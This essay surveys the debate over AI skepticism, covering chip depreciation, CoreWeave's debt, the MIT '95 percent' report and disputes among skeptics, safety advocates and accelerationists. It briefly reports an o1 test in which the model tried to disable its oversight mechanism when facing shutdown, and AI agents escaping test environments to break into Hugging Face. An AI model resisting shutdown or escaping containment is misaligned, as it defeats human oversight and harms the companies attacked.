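In November 2025, Michael Burry, the investor known for betting against the US housing market before 2008, accused companies that buy AI chips of overstating their profits by assuming the chips would last too long. If a company buys a chip for $30,000 and expects it to last three years, it charges $10,000 a year against its profits. If it assumes six years, it charges $5,000, so its reported profits are $5,000 a year higher for the first three years. If the chip stops earning money after those three years, the company has to write off the remaining $15,000 at once.

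Burry estimated in a post on X that the big technology companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. According to Fortune (2025), he thought this would inflate profits by 26.9 percent at Oracle and 20.8 percent at Meta. He called the practice a common fraud, which seems too strong. Companies publish the lifetimes they assume for their equipment, and investors can recalculate depreciation with different ones, as he did. The choice of lifetime also doesn't change how much cash a company has spent.

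The industry's main answer is that customers want more computing than anyone can supply. Singh, a commentator on AI investment, put Microsoft's unfilled Azure orders at roughly $80 billion in 2026. The newsletter Neural Foundry argued against Burry that older chips still earn money on inference after newer ones take over training.

This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the data centers will stand empty. It is a weaker reply to Kupperman, because a company that sells computing below its full cost can expect more demand than it can meet. Kedrosky raised another objection, telling Krugman that a data center full of these chips was like "a warehouse full of bananas" and that the chips deteriorated mainly through wear. Training runs a chip at full load day and night, in constant heat, whereas inference is more intermittent. If he is right, a chip that has spent years training models may not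 last long when it is moved to inference.

### CoreWeave

In March 2025, Zitron had criticized a more exposed company, CoreWeave, which began as a cryptocurrency miner and now buys Nvidia's chips, largely with borrowed money, and rents them out. In *CoreWeave Is A Time Bomb*, he examined the prospectus for its initial public offering. The company had lost $863 million in 2024 on revenue of $1.9 billion, and owed about $8 billion. Microsoft supplied 62 percent of the revenue and one other customer supplied 15 percent. He reasoned that the other customer was probably Nvidia, which also owned part of CoreWeave and had reportedly agreed to rent back its own chips for $1.3 billion.

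Zitron found it "unclear how this company will last the next six months". It did last, and a trader's blog that had admired his article later ran a post about the company titled *SoarWeave*. Zitron had also made the debt look worse than it was. He listed "at least $892 million a year in interest payments" on a loan of $2.3 billion, but at the rate he gave, about 14 percent, the interest would be less than $330 million a year. His figure makes sense only if it includes repaying the loan itself.

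Zitron's description of CoreWeave's weaknesses was more accurate than his forecast. The real estate association PREA reported in 2026 that companies like CoreWeave were borrowing at 14 to 17 percent, with two customers providing 70 percent of revenue. CoreWeave survived because lenders and customers kept backing it, much as investors did with OpenAI.

Of these commentators, only Zitron has a clear connection to Bluesky. The notes to his podcast *Monologue* on CoreWeave list his Bluesky account with his X, Instagram and Threads accounts. Burry posted on X. Kupperman and Kedrosky published on their own sites, and readers copied the striking passages to social networks.

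### How 5 percent became 95

In the same month as Kupperman's first article, *The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025) reported that "95% of organizations are getting zero return" from generative AI, which gave skeptics a simpler number. The four authors worked with NANDA, a project at the MIT Media Lab that develops ways for AI agents to find and interact with one another. They interviewed representatives of 52 organizations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences, and reviewed more than 300 publicly announced AI projects. They called their findings preliminary, and the only reviewer they named was one of the four authors.

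The evidence for the 95 percent is a chart that shows how far organizations had got with two sorts of AI:

| Stage | General chatbots, such as ChatGPT | Custom or task-specific tools |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluated | 80% | 60% |
| Piloted | 50% | 20% |
| Successfully implemented | 40% | 5% |

The 5 percent is the share of all organizations that had successfully implemented a custom tool. Four-fifths had never piloted one, so they had no pilot that could fail. The success rate was 8 percent among organizations that had evaluated custom tools and 25 percent among those that had piloted one, which makes the failure rate for pilots 75 percent. For general chatbots, the failure rate among organizations that piloted them was only 20 percent.

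"Zero return" was also wrong because a tool could fall short of the report's definitions of success and still have a return. Under the chart, Challapally and colleagues defined success as a tool that users or executives had credited with a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit. In the appendix, they defined it as deployment beyond the pilot phase with measurable results, and said they measured returns six months after the pilot. A tool that saved a little money would fail the first test, and one that took a year to pay off might fail the second.

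The headline also leaves out chatbots, which the report discounted because they mainly helped individuals rather than profits. Only 40 percent of the companies had bought an official subscription, but workers at more than 90 percent regularly used personal AI tools for their jobs. One corporate lawyer, whose firm had spent $50,000 on a system for analyzing contracts, drafted with ChatGPT instead because she thought its output was better. Private use like this may do little for a company's accounts if employees keep the time they save, so a lack of profit is poor evidence that AI is useless at work.

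The figure had changed again by the time it reached the public. Estrada (2025), in *MIT report*, a Fortune story of August 18, said that 95 percent of generative AI pilots were failing, and gave the sample as 150 interviews and 350 employees. The mistake about pilots came partly from the report itself, which described the 95 percent as a "failure rate for enterprise AI solutions". Few readers could check the report. Sanders, in *Why to be Skeptical of the MIT Report Headlines*, recalled that people who wanted it had to fill in a form, and that he got no response. Days later Ethan Mollick was still asking where to find a copy.

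### The fall in share prices

On Tuesday, August 19, the day after the Fortune story, the Nasdaq fell 1.4 percent. Nvidia fell 3.5 percent, Oracle 5.9 percent and Palantir, which sells data-analysis software, 9.4 percent (Fortune, 2025). Many people blamed the MIT report, but there were other likely causes. Nolan (2025), in *U.S. tech stocks slide after Altman warns of ‘bubble’ in AI*, pointed to Sam Altman's remarks the week before comparing the AI boom to the dot-com bubble. Smith (2025) noted that the short seller Andrew Left had just renewed his attack on Palantir. A UBS strategist quoted in the Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2025) called the report one possible contributor, and the newspaper suggested that complaints about high share prices may have mattered more.

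The finding was not unusual. Kahn (2025), in *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors*, noted that the consulting firm Capgemini had found in 2023 that 88 percent of AI pilots never reached production, and that the stock market had not reacted. He thought investors were looking for reasons to sell. The sell-off was brief, and the Nasdaq 100 ended August down 0.16 percent (Fortune, 2025).

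The business press did more than Bluesky to spread the 95 percent figure. Forbes, Axios and Harvard Business Review repeated it, and it suited people who already thought AI was oversold. Zitron is usually quick to question numbers that favor the industry. When Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment told him that corporations were spending billions on AI licenses, he asked, "Where are you getting that number from?" Few of the people who repeated the 95 percent figure asked where it came from.

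The fullest criticism came six months later from the podcaster Rob Wiblin (2026), who pointed out that 5 percent of 52 organizations is two or three, so one or two different answers would have changed the headline. He also objected that all four authors were developing or selling agent technology, which the report recommended as the remedy. Challapally and colleagues blamed failed projects on tools that could not learn or remember, named NANDA among the frameworks that would fix this, and warned buyers that the window was "rapidly closing". Their own respondents ranked unwillingness to adopt new tools as the biggest obstacle and the quality of the models' output second. Kahn saw no sign that NANDA had skewed the results, but readers should know about the authors' interest in agent technology.

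Wiblin overcorrected in places. He said a quarter of custom projects "rapidly turn a profit", but the report also counted productivity gains as success, and a quarter of the organizations that ran pilots is the same two or three organizations. He also made the kind of error he was criticizing when he wrote at one point that over 90 percent of staff used AI regularly. The finding was that over 90 percent of companies had staff who did.

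McKinsey's global survey of 2025, which had 1,993 respondents in 105 countries, is a better guide, although it too relies on what managers say. Eighty-eight percent said their organizations used AI, and 61 percent reported no effect on company-wide earnings before interest and taxes. This supports a milder version of the skeptics' claim, but 39 percent did report an effect, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that 95 percent get nothing.

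### Where the spending stood in late 2026

Data-center construction did not slow after Kupperman's calculations and the scare over the MIT report. Singh put the 2026 capex plans of Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle at $660 billion to $690 billion. Under Kupperman's original assumptions of a ten-year life and a 25 percent margin, that spending adds about $270 billion to the $160 billion in annual revenue already needed to cover the 2025 spending. If the average life is five years, the total is around $860 billion a year.

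Singh set this spending against roughly $25 billion in revenue from direct AI services. That figure must leave out a good deal, since OpenAI alone was selling at nearly twice that pace by September, but no outsider can supply the right one. Zitron, in *Premium* (2026), complained on November 20 that the hyperscalers credit AI with the growth of their cloud businesses without disclosing how much revenue it brings in. He is right, and without that number no one can finish Kupperman's calculation. Some of the cloud revenue also comes from AI companies in which the hyperscalers own shares, so part of it may be money they invested in those companies.

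Investors had become harder to please. Shares in all four of the big companies that reported results in July fell that day, even though the companies had beaten expectations. IEEE ComSoc (2026) cited a Bank of America figure showing that hyperscalers had raised more than $300 billion in debt so far that year, against $136 billion in all of 2025. The risk varies by borrower. PREA noted that investors priced a $27 billion bond for Meta's Hyperion data center almost as if it were US government debt. Meta can repay its loans from advertising revenue if AI disappoints, while CoreWeave has little besides its chips and a few contracts.

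Tunguz estimated that lenders who make loans backed by chips were counting on the chips to hold their value for four to six years. The shortage of computing helps them for now, because a company that cannot get enough new chips has a strong reason to keep the old ones running. But the shortage would have to last for years to prove Burry wrong, because his forecast runs to the end of 2028.

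## The quarrel with safety advocates and accelerationists

Kupperman expected AI to replace skilled workers eventually but still thought the data centers would lose money. Zitron doubted the technology itself, which put him at odds with safety advocates and accelerationists, who cared little about data centers but thought AI was about to change the world. Those two groups agree that AI is powerful or soon will be, but disagree about whether companies should build it quickly. Many skeptics think AI isn't powerful, so the argument about speed seems to them beside the point. In *The real AI fight*, the novelist and technology activist Doctorow (2023) described accelerationists and effective altruists, members of the charitable movement many safety advocates come from, as agreeing about "something genuinely stupid".

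Skeptics share the safety advocates' distrust of AI companies. Zitron calls his attitude "skepticism of power and capital", and many safety advocates could describe theirs the same way. But he suspects executives of lying about what they can build, while safety advocates worry that the companies will actually build it.

### Newton's two camps

Casey Newton, a technology journalist who co-hosts the New York Times podcast *Hard Fork*, tried to sort AI's critics into two groups in early December 2024, after a conference on AI in Berkeley. In Platformer's *The phony comforts of AI skepticism*, he wrote that critics outside the industry, who published in newsletters and on social networks, believed that AI is "fake and sucks", while people who worked on AI or studied it believed that it is "real and dangerous". Newton agreed with the second group. He accused the first of taking comfort in the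 belief that AI would soon disappear instead of planning for the harm it could do.

By "real," Newton meant a genuine innovation that would probably support a large and profitable industry. ChatGPT had 300 million weekly users, and technology companies planned to spend $250 billion on AI infrastructure the following year. He listed things AI had done in 2024, such as detecting tuberculosis from a patient's voice and piecing together fragments of the Epic of Gilgamesh. As evidence of danger, he quoted Amazon's chief security officer, who said the number of attempted attacks the company saw each day had risen from about 100 million to 750 million within six or seven months. He also cited OpenAI's tests of o1. When testers gave the model information suggesting that it would be shut down, it tried to disable the mechanism overseeing it 5 percent of the time.

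Newton's evidence is uneven. OpenAI could have 300 million users and lose money on them, as Zitron had been arguing for months. Planned spending shows what companies expect, and Newton admitted that investors had been badly wrong about crypto. His quotation from Amazon gives a number of attacks but not how many involved AI. His best evidence was that GPT-4 correctly answered a set of questions that GPT-2 and GPT-3 had got wrong. Gary Marcus, a retired psychology professor at New York University and a prominent critic of language models, had published the questions. Newton complained that skeptics were "staring at the floor" of AI's abilities while its developers raised the ceiling.

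### The replies to Newton

The essay was very badly received on Bluesky. Zitron called its rhetoric "disgraceful" in one of several posts that Marcus collected in *Hard-forked! Casey Newton's distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*. Marcus replied the next day that a stupid AI can be dangerous too. He argued that a model that generates text without regard for facts is useful for propaganda, and that one that makes things up could end up being used to choose targets for weapons. He also complained that Newton had associated him with the view that superintelligence might never arrive, although he had just told Newton by email that human-level AI would come, but not soon and not without new ideas. He suspected that some of the achievements on Newton's list came from specialized systems rather than generative AI.

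Marcus was right about the false choice and his own opinions, and probably about the list, though he was guessing. He was much less accurate about progress. He told Newton that developers had trained newer models to answer his published examples, and in a second reply, *Casey (Newton) Strikes Out*, he argued that gains had shrunk since the early 2020s. His latest evidence was that Google's Gemini 2 had beaten its predecessor by less than a point on one benchmark. The improvement in models over the next two years was strong evidence against him. He did make one good hedge, telling Newton that if generative AI kept improving, it would probably be because of "other things beyond more data and compute". Training on problems with checkable answers fits that description, though the result was still a large language model.

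Ongweso (2024), in *The phony comforts of the AI industry's useful idiots*, objected that Newton counted users but never asked why companies offered these products or how they fitted a business model. This objection was stronger than the complaints about tone, because Newton had himself defined "real" partly in terms of profit. Ongweso went too far in suggesting that Newton's approach would probably overlook deepfakes and assassination drones so long as enough people used chatbots. Newton had reported on deepfakes and said so in a follow-up for subscribers, according to Disconnect's *Dismissing critics has "real and dangerous" consequences*, which is otherwise scathing about him. Disconnect also recalled that Newton had come to regret trying to "keep an open mind" about crypto. Skeptics who had been right about crypto had some reason to be impatient when told to keep an open mind again.

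Dave Karpf, a professor at George Washington University, admitted that he had said on Bluesky that AI was fake and sucked, but he asked people to judge skeptics by their longer work. In *Weighing in on Casey Newton's "AI is fake and sucks" debate*, he explained that a technology can do damage by working as promised on a huge scale, or by failing after important institutions have come to depend on it. His example was ShotSpotter, which sells police departments microphones that are supposed to locate gunfire. Journalists initially worried about surveillance, but years later an audit in New York found that the system wasted officers' time.

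Karpf conceded that skeptics had often refused to admit how fast AI was improving, but he asked why people forgave the optimists' mistakes so readily. In 2016, for example, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that medical schools should stop training radiologists because AI would replace them within five years. Karpf's rule is to be less forgiving of a wrong prediction the more powerful the person making it, since a promise from Sam Altman or Elon Musk can raise billions of dollars or stop a public project. The rule is a sensible way to decide whom to watch, but it doesn't help decide who is right about AI. Zitron is less powerful than Altman, but that doesn't make the wrong predictions Luu documented in his record any less wrong.

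Zitron gave his full answer a few months later, in *The Phony Comforts of AI Optimism*. He left most of the rebuttal to Ongweso and accused Newton and his co-host, Kevin Roose, of "a cynical marketing campaign" like their earlier enthusiasm for the metaverse and NFTs. When Wired profiled Zitron in October 2025, Newton gave the magazine a quote that Longreads (2025) described as one of the most vitriolic its reviewer had ever read in a profile.

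### Riley's groups

The most useful reply came from Benjamin Riley, who writes about AI in education and considers himself a skeptic. His *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?* (2024) divided the movement into eight groups and put Marcus alone in a ninth.

| Group | What its members mostly think | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive scientists | Language models reason poorly, and making them bigger won't fix it | Melanie Mitchell, François Chollet |
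| Neuroscientists and linguists | Fluent language is not the same as understanding | Ev Fedorenko, Tom McCoy |
| Critics of AI art and literature | Art expresses something essential about being human | Ted Chiang |
| Education skeptics | AI is overhyped and does students' thinking for them | Audrey Watters, Dan Meyer |
| Scholars of AI and society | AI continues a history of technology as a tool of oppression | Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender |
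| "Neo-Luddite" commentators | The business model is bad and so is the effect on workers | Ed Zitron, Brian Merchant |
| Skeptics of AI doom | AI is useful and sometimes harmful but won't kill everyone | Arvind Narayanan, Timothy B. Lee |
| Technical skeptics | People should understand how the tools work and where they fail | Simon Willison |
| Gary Marcus | A mixture of several of these | – |

Riley concluded that seven of the eight groups did not believe that AI was fake or that it sucked. For Zitron's group, his answer was "Kind of." When he pressed Newton on Bluesky to name skeptics other than Marcus, Newton named only Zitron and *Pivot to AI*, a site by Amy Castor and David Gerard, who belong to Zitron's group. Newton's description fit that group fairly well, but he was wrong to apply it to everyone else, especially Marcus.

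The groups also disagree among themselves. Lee, whom Riley listed among the skeptics of doom, was the journalist who later found the missing and repeated dates in Zitron's spreadsheet. Willison (2024), who uses these models a great deal, thought his own label sounded right. Riley admitted that he had left out economics, among other subjects, so his scheme has no obvious place for Kupperman, Kedrosky or Burry. *The AI Skeptics* (2026), an episode of the podcast The Last Invention, used only three positions: AI is a con (Zitron), language models are the wrong path to human-level AI (Marcus), and AI is powerful but will spread slowly (Narayanan). This division is cruder than Riley's list but easier to test, because each position implies something different about the future.

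### Whether talk of danger is marketing

Skeptics often say that AI companies talk about catastrophe to make their products sound impressive. Zitron complains more about journalists. In a passage from the summer of 2025 that readers reposted as *I feel that there is a massive double standard*, he wrote that skeptics have to prove every point, while an optimist can write "an entire feature about fan fiction in the New York Times". He meant *AI 2027*, a forecast in story form in which AI companies race to build a superintelligence. Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, a newsletter connected with Emily Bender, also called it fan fiction and said policymakers were already distracted enough by "the boosters' baubles and the doomers' disasters".

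Others accused the companies directly. Brian Merchant argued in the Los Angeles Times in 2023 that the fear suited OpenAI, and Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* took up his argument with the line "The paranoia is the marketing". By this reasoning, a product that might end the world must be extremely capable, and investors pay for capability. Disconnect added that lawmakers who accept the idea of superintelligence tend to regulate AI in ways the industry likes. In June 2026, Bode's *Selling You The End Of The World* described doomsday stories as free marketing before the big AI companies sold shares to the public.

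Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, answered this when he resigned in September 2026. "This is not a marketing stunt," he wrote, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). He thought executives were, if anything, more frightened in private than they admitted to reporters. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with him and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. Their colleague Samuel Marks wrote that senior employees were the most concerned. According to Fortune, he said companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible rivals.

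Many people find this explanation incredible. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs a program on the future of AI at Cambridge, told Transformer, a publication about AI, how it sounds to a newcomer: "Either they're complete psychopaths or they don't really believe that." But the marketing theory fits Coxon poorly. He had not been at Anthropic long enough for his shares to vest, so a higher valuation would earn him nothing, according to Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun*, though he did get enormous publicity. Hubinger stayed at the company and may well have a stake in it, but he also wrote that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence, which would be strange marketing. This is good evidence that these people mean what they say, but much weaker evidence that they are right about extinction.

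The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is a better test because it doesn't depend on anyone's sincerity. OpenAI was evaluating the hacking abilities of its AI agents when some of them attacked Hugging Face, which had hosted van Strien's dataset. According to Fortune, Marks wrote in September that models from more than one developer had recently escaped from test environments and broken into real companies. Members of Congress responded by proposing an AI kill switch, which Platformer covered in *Congress proposes an AI kill switch*. It is hard to imagine a company arranging break-ins like these as publicity. The Hugging Face attack shows that AI can do serious damage its makers did not intend, though not that it will kill everyone. It also supports Marcus's point to Newton that a system need not be superintelligent to be dangerous.

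The skeptics have a better case when they compare Anthropic's warnings with its conduct. In April 2026 the company announced Mythos, a model it considered too dangerous for the general public, and gave it to Apple, Google, Microsoft and others to find and fix flaws in their software, as Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* described. In June it released a model of the same class to everyone, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Marcus, in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, called this pattern "Scare, hype, release" and traced it to 2019, when OpenAI said that GPT-2 was too dangerous to release. Several people behind that announcement later founded Anthropic.

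According to TNW's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Anthropic had also abandoned one of its safety commitments in February. But the same timeline shows that the White House forced two of the company's models offline worldwide in June on national security grounds, which must have cost Anthropic sales. A warning can be sincere and still attract investors, and a company can believe its own warnings and go ahead anyway. Marketing may explain when some of the warnings came and how loudly the companies made them, but it can't explain what happened at Hugging Face.

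### Whether the left was missing out

Since Bluesky's users were overwhelmingly opposed to Trump, the argument about dismissing AI was also an argument about the left. The election forecaster Nate Silver wrote in January 2025 that the left was "totally out to lunch" on AI, and noted that Bernie Sanders had posted about it only once. Read quotes the passage in *The AI backlash backlash*. Dan Kagan-Kans made the case at length in *The left is missing out on AI*, published in Transformer early in 2026.

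Kagan-Kans argued that left-wing magazines had decided that language models merely predict the next word and so could not matter much. He traced the idea to Bender, who with three colleagues coined the phrase "stochastic parrots" in 2021. Bender holds that a system trained only on text cannot, even in principle, learn what words mean. This is a claim about meaning, so no improvement in the models could disprove it, but people who repeated it secondhand took it for a claim about what the models would be able to do. Kagan-Kans compared them to climate skeptics who point out that carbon dioxide is only 0.04 percent of the atmosphere, a correct figure that doesn't measure how much the gas warms the planet.

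He thought this mattered for policy because nobody needs to regulate a fake technology, and people who expect a bubble to burst can just wait. The magazine n+1 predicted in the fall of 2025 that progress would stall, a few weeks before three much stronger models came out. He wrote that hardly anyone on the left was working out what a basic income should look like if AI took people's jobs, or whether treaties could slow a race to superintelligence. He also thought left-wing writers contradicted themselves by saying both that bosses were replacing workers with AI and that AI could not do the work. That criticism is unfair, since an employer can replace people with something worse.

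Kagan-Kans criticized politicians less, and by then Sanders was warning urgently about AI. Kagan-Kans also described how hostile Bluesky could be. When Mollick cut back on posting there, a fairly well-known journalist on the left replied, "Maybe we can chase him off the goddamn earth too."

Gita Jackson answered him in Aftermath's *The Left Doesn't Hate Technology, We Hate Being Exploited*. Jackson pointed out that leftists love high-speed rail and mRNA vaccines, and that they ask who benefits from any technology. In Jackson's view, AI had so far mainly benefited the people selling it. This is a serious objection, and even someone who believes AI works very well can make it. Jackson weakened it by insisting that next-word prediction stays simple even when a computer does it billions of times. Simple steps can add up to very complicated results, and Jackson's evidence, that models miscount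 the Rs in "strawberry", was already old.

Jackson also quoted Merchant, who attributed the debate to "another concerted, industry-led hype cycle" intended to raise AI companies' value before they sold shares and to prepare the way for federal money. According to Catherine Bracy in *The Critics are Right*, Merchant also argued that the left was already leading on AI. Bracy's organization, TechEquity, leads a coalition of more than 40 labor, civil rights and consumer groups working on AI rules in California, so the left clearly had a policy. Yet she mostly sided with Kagan-Kans. Her coalition starts from the assumption that AI will have profound effects, and she thought progressives could hardly win the public over while some of them called it inconsequential. Kagan-Kans seems to have been right about the magazines but too quick to apply his point to the whole movement.

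In a post that Willison quoted in September 2025, Anil Dash agreed with the substance of nearly all the common criticisms of AI but said that competing to phrase them scathingly had done "zero to slow down adoption".

### What the accelerationists said

Accelerationists have published very little about Zitron or Bluesky under their own names. The clearest case of them discussing either is the post on an accelerationist Reddit forum that prompted Luu's review. They aim their longer essays at safety advocates. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) begin *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* with "Our critics tell us that our work will destroy the world", and complain that no single text sets out the safety community's argument. The three run Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate work. Their choice of opponent makes sense because someone who thinks AI will fail is no great threat to the people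 building it, whereas safety advocates want laws that could stop the work.

Kelsey Piper, a journalist who has written about the risks of AI for years, made the most thorough attack on Zitron from someone who thinks AI is powerful. For *AI's biggest critic has lost the plot* (The Argument, 2026), she read several hundred thousand words of his work and found that his conclusion had stayed the same while his reasons changed. In 2024 he argued that businesses weren't using AI and that it wasn't getting more efficient. By April 2026 businesses were paying for it, the price of GPT-4's level of ability had fallen about a thousandfold, and Zitron was alleging fraud. He wrote that he had no proof but "would bet" that OpenAI counted free usage as revenue. The audited accounts he published two months later don't cover the months he was writing about, but they make the accusation look less likely.

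Piper also noticed that Zitron criticizes the industry both for building too many data centers and for failing to build the ones it has announced. Every canceled data center leaves the companies with less to pay for, so the second complaint weakens the first. But she also wrote that the people running these companies were not very trustworthy, and that "we desperately need better skepticism".

### Measures both sides supported

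During their quarrel, Newton and Marcus agreed that the United States needed a dedicated AI regulator. Marcus also wanted an international treaty. He wrote that he would bet heavily that language models were running out of room to improve, but "I wouldn't bet the entire species on it". He argued that even a 5 percent chance of being wrong was reason to start on a treaty at once, because treaties tend to take a decade. This is probably the best argument for skeptics to support safety measures, since they can accept it without changing their minds about the technology.

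Cal Newport, a computer scientist, reached a similar position for different reasons. He had accused AI companies of "doom trolling" in *Dear AI Companies*. After Coxon's resignation, he called for intervention against them in *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*. He still did not believe in superintelligence, but he was alarmed that the companies' employees believed in it, thought it might kill everyone and kept working on it. "They're far too weird for us to expect them to ever act reasonably," he wrote.

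The clearest joint statement is the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which came out of a New Orleans conference hosted by the Future of Life Institute, a safety organization. Bracy attended, along with religious leaders, right-leaning influencers and parents whose children had been harmed by AI. She had never met 97 percent of the people there. The declaration they wrote combined limits on corporate power with protection for families. It shows that part of the left and a safety group could agree on principles, though Bracy had never dismissed AI. She also complained that safety groups had more money than hers and seemed to "save their harshest critiques for us".
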